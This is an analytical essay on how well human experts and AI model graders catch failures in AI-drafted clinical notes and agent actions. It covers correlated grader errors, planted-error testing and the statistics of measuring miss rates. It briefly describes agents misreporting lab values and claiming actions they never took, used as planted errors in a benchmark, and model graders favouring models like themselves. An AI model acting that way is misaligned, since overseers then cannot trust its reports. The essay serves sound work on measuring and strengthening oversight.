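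Chance alone could produce much of this agreement in nearly four cases out of five. The physicians decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, corrects for chance and reports a kappa of 0.512 between two physicians, who agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. That kappa is somewhat lower than the average between pairs of physicians on the German exam-style questions.

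A hospital is unlikely to resolve disagreement between physicians by choosing its reviewers more carefully. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences between physicians, such as general leniency, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The wording of the criteria and the medical specialty also made little difference to whether physicians disagreed.

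Missing information had a clearer effect on whether reviewers disagreed. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving reviewers the patient's record and the full conversation is a sensible way to reduce disagreement, though even missing information explained only about 3% of it.

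Physicians disagreed mostly about borderline replies and tended to agree about those that were clearly good or bad. This is partly true by definition, since Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same votes. The pattern still makes disagreement a poor excuse for the errors in Biro and colleagues' study, because few doctors would defend calling ketoacidosis a stomach bug once someone had pointed out the mistake.

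### Ways to catch more

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a system on this principle and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assess the case independently, and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two assessments. The trial tested diagnosis, which is a different task from checking a finished draft.

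For a clinical note, the doctor could jot down the allergies, new drugs and main diagnosis before opening the scribe's draft. This would take about a minute and help the doctor catch the omissions that are hardest to see. Writing a complete note first would be safer, but it would leave little reason to use the scribe.

#### A second reader

Breast screening services commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. In Victoria, Australia, a third settles any disagreement, as Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They cite laboratory work showing that double reading does little to reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, because two searchers tend to miss the same targets.

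Majority voting can even make things worse. If each of three reviewers independently catches a failure with probability p, the majority catches it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If reviewers judge independently and each has less than an even chance of catching a failure, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer is. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found such a case among students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more than a single student did. Flagging an item whenever any reviewer flags it can't miss more failures than a single reviewer would, but it lets through every reviewer's false alarms.

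Epping and colleagues also tested a way to make groups of reviewers more accurate, using 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Some answered yes or no to whether each cell was cancerous, and others gave a probability. The platform mixed in images with known answers, which the researchers used to correct the probabilities for each person's bias and then for the group's. With cancer in 20% of the images, groups of nine giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups whose probabilities were corrected missed about 9% and raised false alarms on only about 3% of healthy cells. At the invented price of $15 each, nine experts would cost $135 per draft, so few organisations could afford groups of that size. Asking two or three experts for probabilities is affordable, but would probably help less.

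#### A specific item to verify

Listing the facts and checking each one helped model graders find omissions. The evidence that this helps people is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. If they also read faster in real work, an organisation might mistake their speed and confidence for better review.

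Telling physicians which cases to be suspicious of worked better. In a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) let 72 AI-trained physicians consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Its advice was deliberately wrong in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

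The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Half of the advice was wrong, so there were many errors for the warnings to flag. A green light on a wrong answer could also do harm, as the missing prompts seem to have done in the eye-tracking study.

#### Planted errors

Planting known errors in the work queue makes failures less rare and can show which reviewers miss them. Chen and Howe describe a laboratory baggage task in which searchers viewed a long run of scans, 2% of which contained a target. Researchers interrupted the run with short blocks in which half the scans contained a target, and gave searchers feedback during those blocks. The searchers' miss rate on the rare targets then stayed as low as when targets were common, but they raised more false alarms. The benefit of such a block wears off within a few dozen cases.

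The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. People searching for a rare kind of tool found it more often when another kind of tool appeared frequently, but seeing water bottles often didn't help them find rare guns. By the same logic, planting misspelt drug names probably wouldn't help a doctor notice that allergies had been left out.

Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading, mostly using undergraduates and simple shapes in place of tumours. They raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. People found more of the real targets, but in the more realistic of two experiments, false alarms nearly tripled to around 20% and people were no better at telling targets from background. Chen and Howe concluded that planting targets wasn't worth trying in a clinic.

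That conclusion makes sense for mammography, where a false alarm can send a healthy woman for further tests. It is less persuasive for AI drafts, where a false alarm may take a few minutes to check against the transcript. If a miss would do enough harm, a reviewer who is only more suspicious is still worth paying for. Epping and colleagues produced a similar shift with less effort. When half of the known images in their field experiment were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unknown images and raised more false alarms on healthy ones.

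Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases as a quality audit. They had to invent names and records for each case and block it from any official report. A hospital that planted faulty notes would need to take the same care to keep them out of patients' records.

#### Limits on volume

The argument for limiting how much each expert reviews rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. A physician with 150 AI-written summaries to review in an eight-hour day has about three minutes for each. That is about a third of the time physicians took in the o3-mini study, and too little to compare a summary with the patient's record.

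Reviewers tend to miss rare failures, and limiting how many notes they review won't offset this by itself. In laboratory studies that Chen and Howe review, making people search for longer didn't reduce their misses in difficult tasks. Reviewers have to spend the extra time on a specific check, such as comparing the note's medication list with the transcript.

### Duties that need a person

The law may require expert review even when experts miss many failures. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions the danger of automatically relying on the systems' output. It doesn't set a maximum miss rate.

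The duty doesn't apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges interpret the law. For AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws, they start in August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A tool that only drafts notes or briefs may not count as high-risk.

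Under existing professional liability, a lawyer who files a brief is responsible for its citations, whichever grader checked them. In medicine, Sánchez writes that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong AI recommendation and for rejecting a right one. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims identifying AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to have a better reason for accepting one than that the system produced it.

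Someone also has to decide the cases on which qualified people disagree. HealthBench attributes some of the disagreement between physicians to differences in risk tolerance. A model grader can be trained to predict what most physicians would favor, but that doesn't give it the authority to accept a risk on a patient's behalf. A treating doctor has that authority, within limits the patient sets, and can be asked to explain the decision afterwards.

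## Combining graders whose errors overlap

An organisation that doesn't want to rely on a single grader can use two and hold back any output that either one flags. A failure then gets through only if both graders miss it, so the joint miss rate is

$$m_{\text{both}} = m_1 \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

Suppose two graders each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, the second grader also misses 20% of the failures that the first one missed, and the joint miss rate is 4%. If the second instead misses half of those failures, the joint miss rate is 10%. Testing the graders separately would give 20% for each in both cases. Measuring the joint rate requires running both graders on the same failures and counting the ones that both miss.

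A second grader can miss many of the same failures as the first even when their misses are only moderately correlated. If both graders have the same miss rate m and their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated misses, 1 for identical ones), the second misses a share m + ρ(1 − m) of the failures the first missed. With a miss rate of 20%, a correlation of only 0.375 means the second grader misses half of those failures, compared with 20% if the misses were unrelated.

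Holding back an output when either grader flags it increases false alarms. If each grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs, independently of the other, together they flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. When the graders wrongly flag the same outputs, this total is lower and reviewers waste less time. Holding back an output only when both graders flag it nearly eliminates false alarms, but a failure gets through if either grader misses it. For the overlapping pair above, 30% of failures would get through.

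Two graders can miss the same failures because some failures are harder to spot. In an earlier invented example, the model grader missed 65% of critical omissions and 15% of other failures, or 20% overall. Suppose the organisation adds a second grader with the same rates, and the two miss failures independently within each class. Both graders then miss 6.25% of failures, compared with 4% if their misses were independent across all failures. In 100,000 drafts, the second grader cuts the number of missed critical omissions only from 65 to 42, while other missed failures fall from 135 to 20.

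### The break-even with an overlapping expert

In the main worked example, misses were independent, so the expert missed 7 of the 20 failures that the model grader passed in 10,000 drafts. Now suppose the expert still misses 35% of all failures, but 70% of the 20 that the model grader passed. (The expert would then miss only 26% of the failures that the model grader catches, so a test of the expert alone would show no change.) Fourteen failures get through instead of seven, and the two plans cost the same when

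$$0.9125 + 0.002L = 15.05 + 0.0014L$$

which gives L of about $23,600, up from about $10,900. The expert now reads about 1,570 drafts for each extra failure caught, compared with 725 before. At $20,000 per miss, using both graders on every draft costs $43.05 per draft and using the model grader alone costs $40.91, so the overlap is enough to reverse the earlier choice.

A second model grader is cheap enough to be worth adding even if its errors overlap heavily with the first's. Suppose it costs another $0.05 per draft, has the same 20% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and misses half of the failures the first one missed. Running it and reviewing its flags would add about $0.77 per draft, mostly for the expert's time on new false alarms, and would catch 10 more failures in 10,000 drafts. That is about $770 per miss avoided, compared with about $490 if the two graders' misses were independent.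 Overlap therefore affects the decision to buy a second grader less than it affects how many failures remain.

### What the grader gets to see

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured what exact checks and model graders catch separately and together. Ghafouri used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which AI agents look up test results and submit orders in a simulated health-record system. The benchmark has 300 physician-written tasks, and Ghafouri added 15 on replacing magnesium and potassium.

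Two agents attempted every task twice. Ghafouri assembled 193 correct logs, 137 from these runs and 56 from scripts, and made 416 copies with one planted error each. In some copies, the agent places an order without first looking up the laboratory result it depends on. Six open-weight model graders judged the correct and faulty logs separately.

A grader that flags everything would catch every planted error, so the main measure is *paired discrimination*, which is the share of faulty logs a grader flags minus the share of their correct originals it flags. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that can't tell faulty logs from correct ones scores 0. Mohammadi (2026) used the same measure earlier, in *trajectory-judge*, on a simulated customer-support desk.

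The table shows how the average score changed as the graders saw more of each log. In all four rows, the graders had the same instruction, to examine every step.

| What the model graders saw | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the answer | Correct logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
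| Also the data the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When they saw only the answer, the graders flagged more than half of the logs but were no more likely to flag a faulty log than a sound one. An agent that skips a laboratory check can write the same answer as one that performs it, so a grader that sees only the answer cannot tell the two apart. A panel of any size would fail in the same way if all its members saw only the answer.

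A grader that sees the actions can notice an order for the wrong patient or an implausible dose. It can't tell whether the potassium value in the answer matches the laboratory's, because it doesn't have the laboratory's value. Adding the returned data raised discrimination on misreported values by 0.64.

Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered detection of the same errors by 0.18. The study doesn't establish why, though a fluent explanation may make a wrong number more believable. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 explanations that graders gave for passing a log, and in nine of them the grader stated that the reported value contradicted the record.

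### Rules and model graders together

Ghafouri compared three kinds of grader on the planted errors. The first is the benchmark's own exact check, which compares answers with a key and applies rules to the submitted orders. The second is a stricter set of rules that uses the full health record but no answer key. It verifies the patient's identity, the dose, the required laboratory checks and whether the agent submitted what it reported. The third kind, model graders, received the whole log, including the agent's reasoning.

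| Planted error | Number | Benchmark's check | Stricter rules | Average model grader | Majority of six model graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
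| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The benchmark's check accepted all 38 logs with a skipped laboratory check. It caught every other error, but it needs an answer key, which a hospital doesn't have for live work. The stricter rules and the majority vote of the model graders don't need one, and together they caught 97% of the errors (95% confidence interval 95% to 98%).

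The rules missed 120 errors, and the majority vote of the model graders missed about 56. If those misses were unrelated, about 16 errors, or 3.9%, would have escaped both, but only about 3% did. The two kinds of grader had different gaps. No rule covered wrong codes, but the model graders caught all of them. The model graders passed some logs in which the agent ignored a result or claimed an action it hadn't taken, but the rules caught all of those.

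Misreported values were the only type of error that both kinds of grader sometimes missed, so every error that escaped the combination was of this type. The combination missed roughly a fifth of the 60 misreported values. A hospital whose agents made mainly this kind of error would catch about 80% of failures with the same combination.

Pooling model graders helped much less. The best single grader had a discrimination of 0.81, and combining all six raised it to about 0.85. A majority vote protected against one weak grader. MedGemma, a model with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five graders caught all nine. But the vote also missed some errors that individual graders caught. gpt-oss 120B alone caught 96% of the errors, compared with 87% for the majority, although it also flagged 14% of the correct logs.

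The 97% figure comes without a full measure of false alarms, because Ghafouri accepted a log as correct only if it passed the stricter rules, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on it. The agents' unaltered runs give some indication of how often false alarms might occur. The rules flagged nine of the 587 runs that the benchmark's check accepted. In each of the nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that would justify the decision. Some hospitals would want to know about that, and others would call it a false alarm.

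The same researcher designed the planted errors and the rules, so a 100% catch rate on five types shows mainly that the rules work as intended. Real agents will make errthat nobody thought to plant or write a rule for. The tasks were short, and each faulty log contained only one error. Harm ratings came from a fixed rule without review by clinicians, and only 12 errors had the highest rating, nine of them wrong doses. The study therefore can't establish how well the combination catches the most harmful failures.

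In the support-desk test, adding rules to a model grader would have helped very little. Mohammadi planted 300 errors of six types. The rules caught 200, which were all the errors of four types and none of the other two. A model grader told to check each step caught 257, with no false alarms on 100 correct logs. The catch rates for each type imply that the two together would have caught 259. The model had already found nearly everything the rules could find, and both were weak on replies with an invented promise, since the rules didn't read the reply and the model reliably caught only one of the four promises used in the test.

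### Mistakes that models share

The small gain from pooling six model graders fits earlier evidence that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

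Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Model graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Errors can also overlap between the model that drafts a clinical note and the model that grades it. If both misunderstand a phrase in the transcript the same way, the grader will approve the error.

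Graders with different designs can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a grader that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took 84 ratings on which Jev was wrong and most confident, and compared them with the ratings of three ordinary model graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of those graders' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%, after allowing for each grader's general tendency to rate too high or too low.

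More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of these errors. For a second grader of Jev's type, the ordinary graders repeated 86.5% of the errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. Some of the errors may be defensible opinions, because most of the ratings concerned the quality of essays, conversations and chatbot replies. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and those people had disagreed on 62 of them. Still, a hospital that treats one model's high confidence and another's agreement as separate evidence is probably counting much of the same evidence twice.

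Models from different companies often make the same errors, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Assuming equal error rates, this means that when one of these models is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Across a wider set of leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies as among three of Google's models.

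Leading models and small open-weight models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so using one as a second grader might catch some new failures but raise so many false alarms that those failures would be hard to find.

These studies count wrong passes and wrong flags together, and most of their tasks are very different from a clinical note or a legal brief. The correlations are therefore a poor basis for calculating a particular hospital's joint miss rate. But they do make it a bad default to assume that two model graders err independently.

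### Panels and votes

Statisticians describe the value of a panel by its effective number of independent members. For k graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles checking whether a transcript supports a statement in a note. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

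Agreement among all nine models was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for unanimous independent voters with the same accuracy. On one dataset, the best single model scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%. Many of the items were ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the unanimous errors may be reasonable readings. But the models' errors remained strongly correlated on items where people mostly agreed.

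The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random error, but it can't be converted directly into a miss rate, which also depends on how many votes are needed to flag an output. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check AI-written feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the models caught fewer than a quarter of the invalid comments, and a majority vote caught 19.2%. Flagging a comment whenever at least four models objected worked better, catching 30.9% of invalid comments while passing 95.5% of valid ones, but it still missed the other 69% of invalid comments because fewer than four models objected to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% but wrongly flagged 16.2% of valid comments. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may catch more, but no voting rule can catch a failure that every model passes.

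Running the same model several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated verdicts from the same model on a set of difficult comparisons had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. Taking the majority of five runs instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. In Mohammadi's test, a majority of three runs caught slightly fewer errors than a single run.

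A second review by a different model can catch more errors than a second review by the same model. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* on 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than two in five undetected. Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

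Some evidence also favours larger panels. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, a study from the US bank Wells Fargo, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict which of ten models would agree with human experts on a particular text and average the scores of the most promising ones. These averages correlated better with human scores than the scores of any single model or fixed panel did. The method could help rank drafts by quality, but the study didn't measure how many failures it missed. An average can also hide one model's correct objection.

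### Choosing a second grader

The best second grader is the one that catches the failures the first one misses, and it may not be the most accurate. Models with similar accuracy can make very different kinds of error. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers as correct or incorrect against a key. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, but switching models changed the share of errors that were wrong passes rather than wrong rejections by up to 56.1 percentage points. An organisation that already has a lenient grader therefore gains little from adding another lenient one, even if the new grader is very accurate.

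Exact checks are usually the first thing to add to a model grader, because the team can design them to address a known weakness. In Ghafouri's study that weakness was in catching misreported values, so the obvious next step would be a better rule for comparing each number in the answer with the health record. The support-desk result is a reason not to add rules that only catch failures the model already catches.

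Changing a model grader's evidence or task probably helps more than adding another copy of it. For example, the team could give the grader the record data or have it check a clinical note fact by fact. If the team adds a general-purpose model, a different model is better than another run of the same one. An output should go to review when any grader flags it, unless this produces more false alarms than the team can handle.

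An expert may add protection that another model can't, though the direct evidence is thin. Fox and colleagues point out that reviewers in the physician study of AI-drafted messages caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. If that holds for clinical notes, doctors miss many omissions, but their misses are not concentrated in omissions as the models' are. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models and experts as reviewers of research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to list the same limitations, while the experts listed different, complementary ones. In a small comparison of errors in how the papers presented results, three of the models each found between one and three errors that the human reviewer had missed. Most of the models found none of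 the four errors that the human had caught.

None of these studies measured how often experts miss failures that a model grader has already passed, the rate that moves the break-even from $10,900 to $23,600. Reviewers may defer to the model, so the organisation can probably keep that rate down by hiding the model's verdict until the expert has judged the draft.

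## Measuring a miss rate when failures are rare

An organisation can use its own drafts to measure how often a grader misses failures, and how often an expert misses the failures that the grader has passed. Finding enough failures is difficult. Only failed drafts help to measure a miss rate, and when 1% of drafts are failures, experts have to read about 100 drafts to find one.

A grader that catches every failure in a small test may still have a high miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all n failures in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so after a test with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster, and credited it to Hanley. The rule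 works well when n is above 30.

Showing that a grader misses fewer than 1% of failures takes a test on about 300 failures with no misses. If 1% of drafts contain a failure, experts would have to read about 30,000 random drafts to find that many, which would cost $450,000 at a hypothetical $15 per draft. Published tests are often far smaller. Five of Ghafouri's six model graders caught all nine tenfold overdoses, but a grader that misses 28% of such errors would have a 5% chance of catching all nine.

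Most graders miss some failures, and a small test leaves the miss rate very uncertain. Suppose experts label 1,000 random drafts and find ten failures, two of which the grader passed. The measured miss rate is 20%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 56%. In the worked example, the break-even loss per miss, above which an expert should read every draft, could then be anywhere from about $3,900 to $86,000. Labelling 10,000 drafts, at the same rates, would narrow the interval for the miss rate to 13% to 29% and the range for the break-even loss to about $7,500 to $17,000.

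Teams can get by with less reading, but each way of doing so introduces an error of its own.

### Planting errors

The cheapest way to obtain 300 failures is to create them by putting one error into copies of 300 drafts that experts have confirmed as acceptable. The grader then judges both versions of each draft. The faulty copies give its miss rate, and the originals give its false-alarm rate. At five cents a verdict, running a model grader on 300 pairs costs $30.

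The clean and flawed versions of a test report should differ only in the error. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset with two parts, according to HealthDay's *Fine Tuned Large Language Models Enhance Error ID in Radiology Reports* (2025). One part had 1,656 reports generated by GPT-4, half of them with errors. The other combined 307 error-free reports from a real database with 307 synthetic reports containing errors. In a set like the second one, a grader might learn to recognise machine-written text and score well without finding the errors. One safeguard is to have the model that writes the flawed reports also rewrite the clean ones without adding an error.

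The 3/n rule also assumes that the failures are independent tests. If a team makes 300 errors by deleting the allergy line from 300 similar notes, a grader that catches one will probably catch nearly all of them, so the test provides little evidence about other omissions. Each class of failure needs its own varied set of errors. If a grader misses none of the 30 errors in a class, the upper limit on its miss rate for that class is still about 10%.

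The main weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble real ones. In an earlier invented example, critical omissions made up 10% of failures, and the grader missed 65% of them and 15% of everything else, or 20% overall. If a team planted equal numbers of both kinds, it would measure a miss rate of 40%. If it planted no omissions, it would measure 15%. The team could correct the 40% result by weighting each kind by its real share of failures, but to know those shares it needs a sample of real failures, including the ones its graders usually miss. Weighting can't correct the 15% result, because a team that planted no omissions has no miss rate for them.

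Incident reports, complaints and corrections from past work are better sources of errors to plant than a brainstorming session, though they contain only the failures that someone noticed. A team can also run the grader on the real failures it has and compare the results with those for planted errors. If the grader catches 95% of the planted omissions but only six of 20 real ones, the planted ones were too easy.

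People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study did, so a test in which half the drafts contain errors will probably underestimate an expert's miss rate. Hiding the planted errors at a low rate among ordinary work gives a more realistic figure but takes much longer. A model grader that judges each draft separately isn't affected by how many of the others are faulty.

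### Looking where failures are likely

A team can also find real failures faster by sampling more heavily from the drafts most likely to contain them. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a hospital project that did this for a system that examines photographs of the eye. About 7% of eyes had disease serious enough to refer, so experts would have had to label 1,265 eyes to measure the system's sensitivity to the chosen precision. The researchers used clinical records to assemble a sample in which 18% of eyes had such disease, which reduced the number needed to 492. Either sample would contain about 89 diseased eyes, and that number determines the precision.

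This sample could include only disease that doctors had already recorded. If the doctors and the system under test tend to miss the same cases, the measured miss rate will be too low.

A team can avoid that problem by sampling some drafts from every group and weighting the results by each group's share of all drafts. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 drafts in the example come from long consultations about several drugs, and these contain 60 of the 100 failures. A random sample of 1,000 drafts would contain about ten failures. If experts read 800 of those 1,000 drafts and 200 of the other 9,000, their sample would contain about 49.

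However, the weights can make the estimate unstable. Each risky draft in the sample represents 1.25 drafts, and each ordinary draft represents 45. If the grader missed one failure among the 200 ordinary drafts, it would add 45 to the estimated number of misses, when the true number is 20. There is also a 41% chance that the 200 drafts contain no failures, which would make ordinary drafts look free of failures.

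If the team uses the grader's own confidence to choose which risky drafts to sample, the sample will rarely include failures that the grader passed with high confidence, which are the misses the team knows least about. It is better to choose drafts using information from outside the grader, such as the length of the consultation, a patient's complaint or the verdict of a different kind of grader.

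### Re-grading what the grader passed

Every miss is among the outputs the grader passed, so experts can review a sample of those. Banks do something similar when they investigate transactions just below the threshold for a money-laundering alert. Lawyers have argued about the method in most detail, because US litigation often requires one side to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software helps decide which documents people read, and an *elusion test* samples the discarded ones to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed.

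The miss rate is the share of all relevant documents that a search fails to find. It can differ widely between searches even when the same share of discarded documents is relevant. Suppose a search discards 100,000 documents and a sample shows that 1% of them are relevant, so the search missed about 1,000 relevant documents. If it found 9,000, it missed 10% of the total, but if it found only 1,000, it missed 50%.

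In the invented example, the model grader catches 80 failures and passes 9,425 drafts, 20 of which are also failures. If experts reread 1,000 of the passed drafts, they have about an 11% chance of finding no failures. If they find none, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the share of passed drafts that are failures, which would mean 28 misses and a miss rate of 26%. To show a miss rate below 1% this way, experts would have to reread about 35,000 passed drafts without finding a failure. A smaller sample can still reveal a very high miss rate.

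An elusion test also covers only one of the places where a search can lose documents. In a common method of legal review, software ranks the documents, people read those near the top and mark each as relevant or not, and the software learns from their decisions. The people stop when few relevant documents are turning up, and an elusion test samples only the documents they never read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of e-discovery specialists, uses an invented case of five million documents to show what such a test can miss.

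| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Based on the elusion sample alone, the search seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, a miss rate of 24%. Based on all three samples, it found 225,000 of 605,000, a miss rate of 63%. A person had reviewed most of the missed documents and wrongly marked them as not relevant.

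Elusion samples have also overstated recall in real cases. An ACEDS article by Douglas Forrest quotes a June 2026 study from the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample gave a recall of 100%. When a subject expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the search had treated each document, the recall was 64%. The article also lists five instances from a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues in which elusion-based figures were 16 to 36 percentage points too high. Forrest works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests. But two federal courts, in litigation over Uber and over insulin prices, also rejected plans to use an elusion sample alone.

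Courts have been less definite about what result is good enough. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that the Uber court required the company to disclose its recall but declined to set a minimum.

The estimated miss rate can also be too low when experts make the final decision on drafts that a model grader flags. Suppose the expert wrongly clears 35% of the faulty drafts that the grader flags. Of the 100 failures, 20 get past the grader, 28 get past the expert and 52 are caught. A team that sampled only the grader's passes would estimate a miss rate of 28% (20 of 72 failures), when the actual rate is 48%. The team therefore has to sample the drafts the expert cleared as well.

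The people rereading the drafts should not know which group each one came from. Forrest warns that reviewers may be biased if they know that every document in a sample was originally judged irrelevant. Mixing in some drafts that the grader flagged, and hiding all the earlier verdicts, gives reviewers a reason to keep looking for failures.

### Correcting the flag rate

The number of failures a grader missed is the total number of failures minus the number it caught. A team can estimate the total directly by reading a random sample of drafts. The grader's flags take almost no work to collect, but they can't replace this sample because they leave out the failures the grader missed.

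The Rogan–Gladen correction, (F − f) / (1 − m − f), was proposed in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. With the invented grader's error rates (m and f) and 5.75% of drafts flagged (F), it gives a base rate of 1%, as before.

When failures are rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so the numerator is the small difference between the flag rate and the false-alarm rate. With the same flags, assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% would give an estimated base rate of 2.3%, and assuming 6% would give a negative estimate.

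If experts correctly judge every draft the grader flags, an organisation can work out the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. Suppose 80 of 575 flagged drafts are real failures. The other 495 are false alarms among roughly 9,900 acceptable drafts, a rate of 5%. But the 80 caught failures could be 80% of 100 failures or 40% of 200, and the organisation can find out which only by checking drafts that the grader passed.

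*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. It also compares using a fixed number of expert labels to measure the grader's error rates with using them to estimate the base rate directly. The grader helps most when about half of all outputs are failures. For the invented grader and a base rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives a variance for the corrected estimate that is almost nine times that of the direct estimate, even if the grader judges an unlimited number of drafts, so the experts would do better to label random drafts and ignore the grader.

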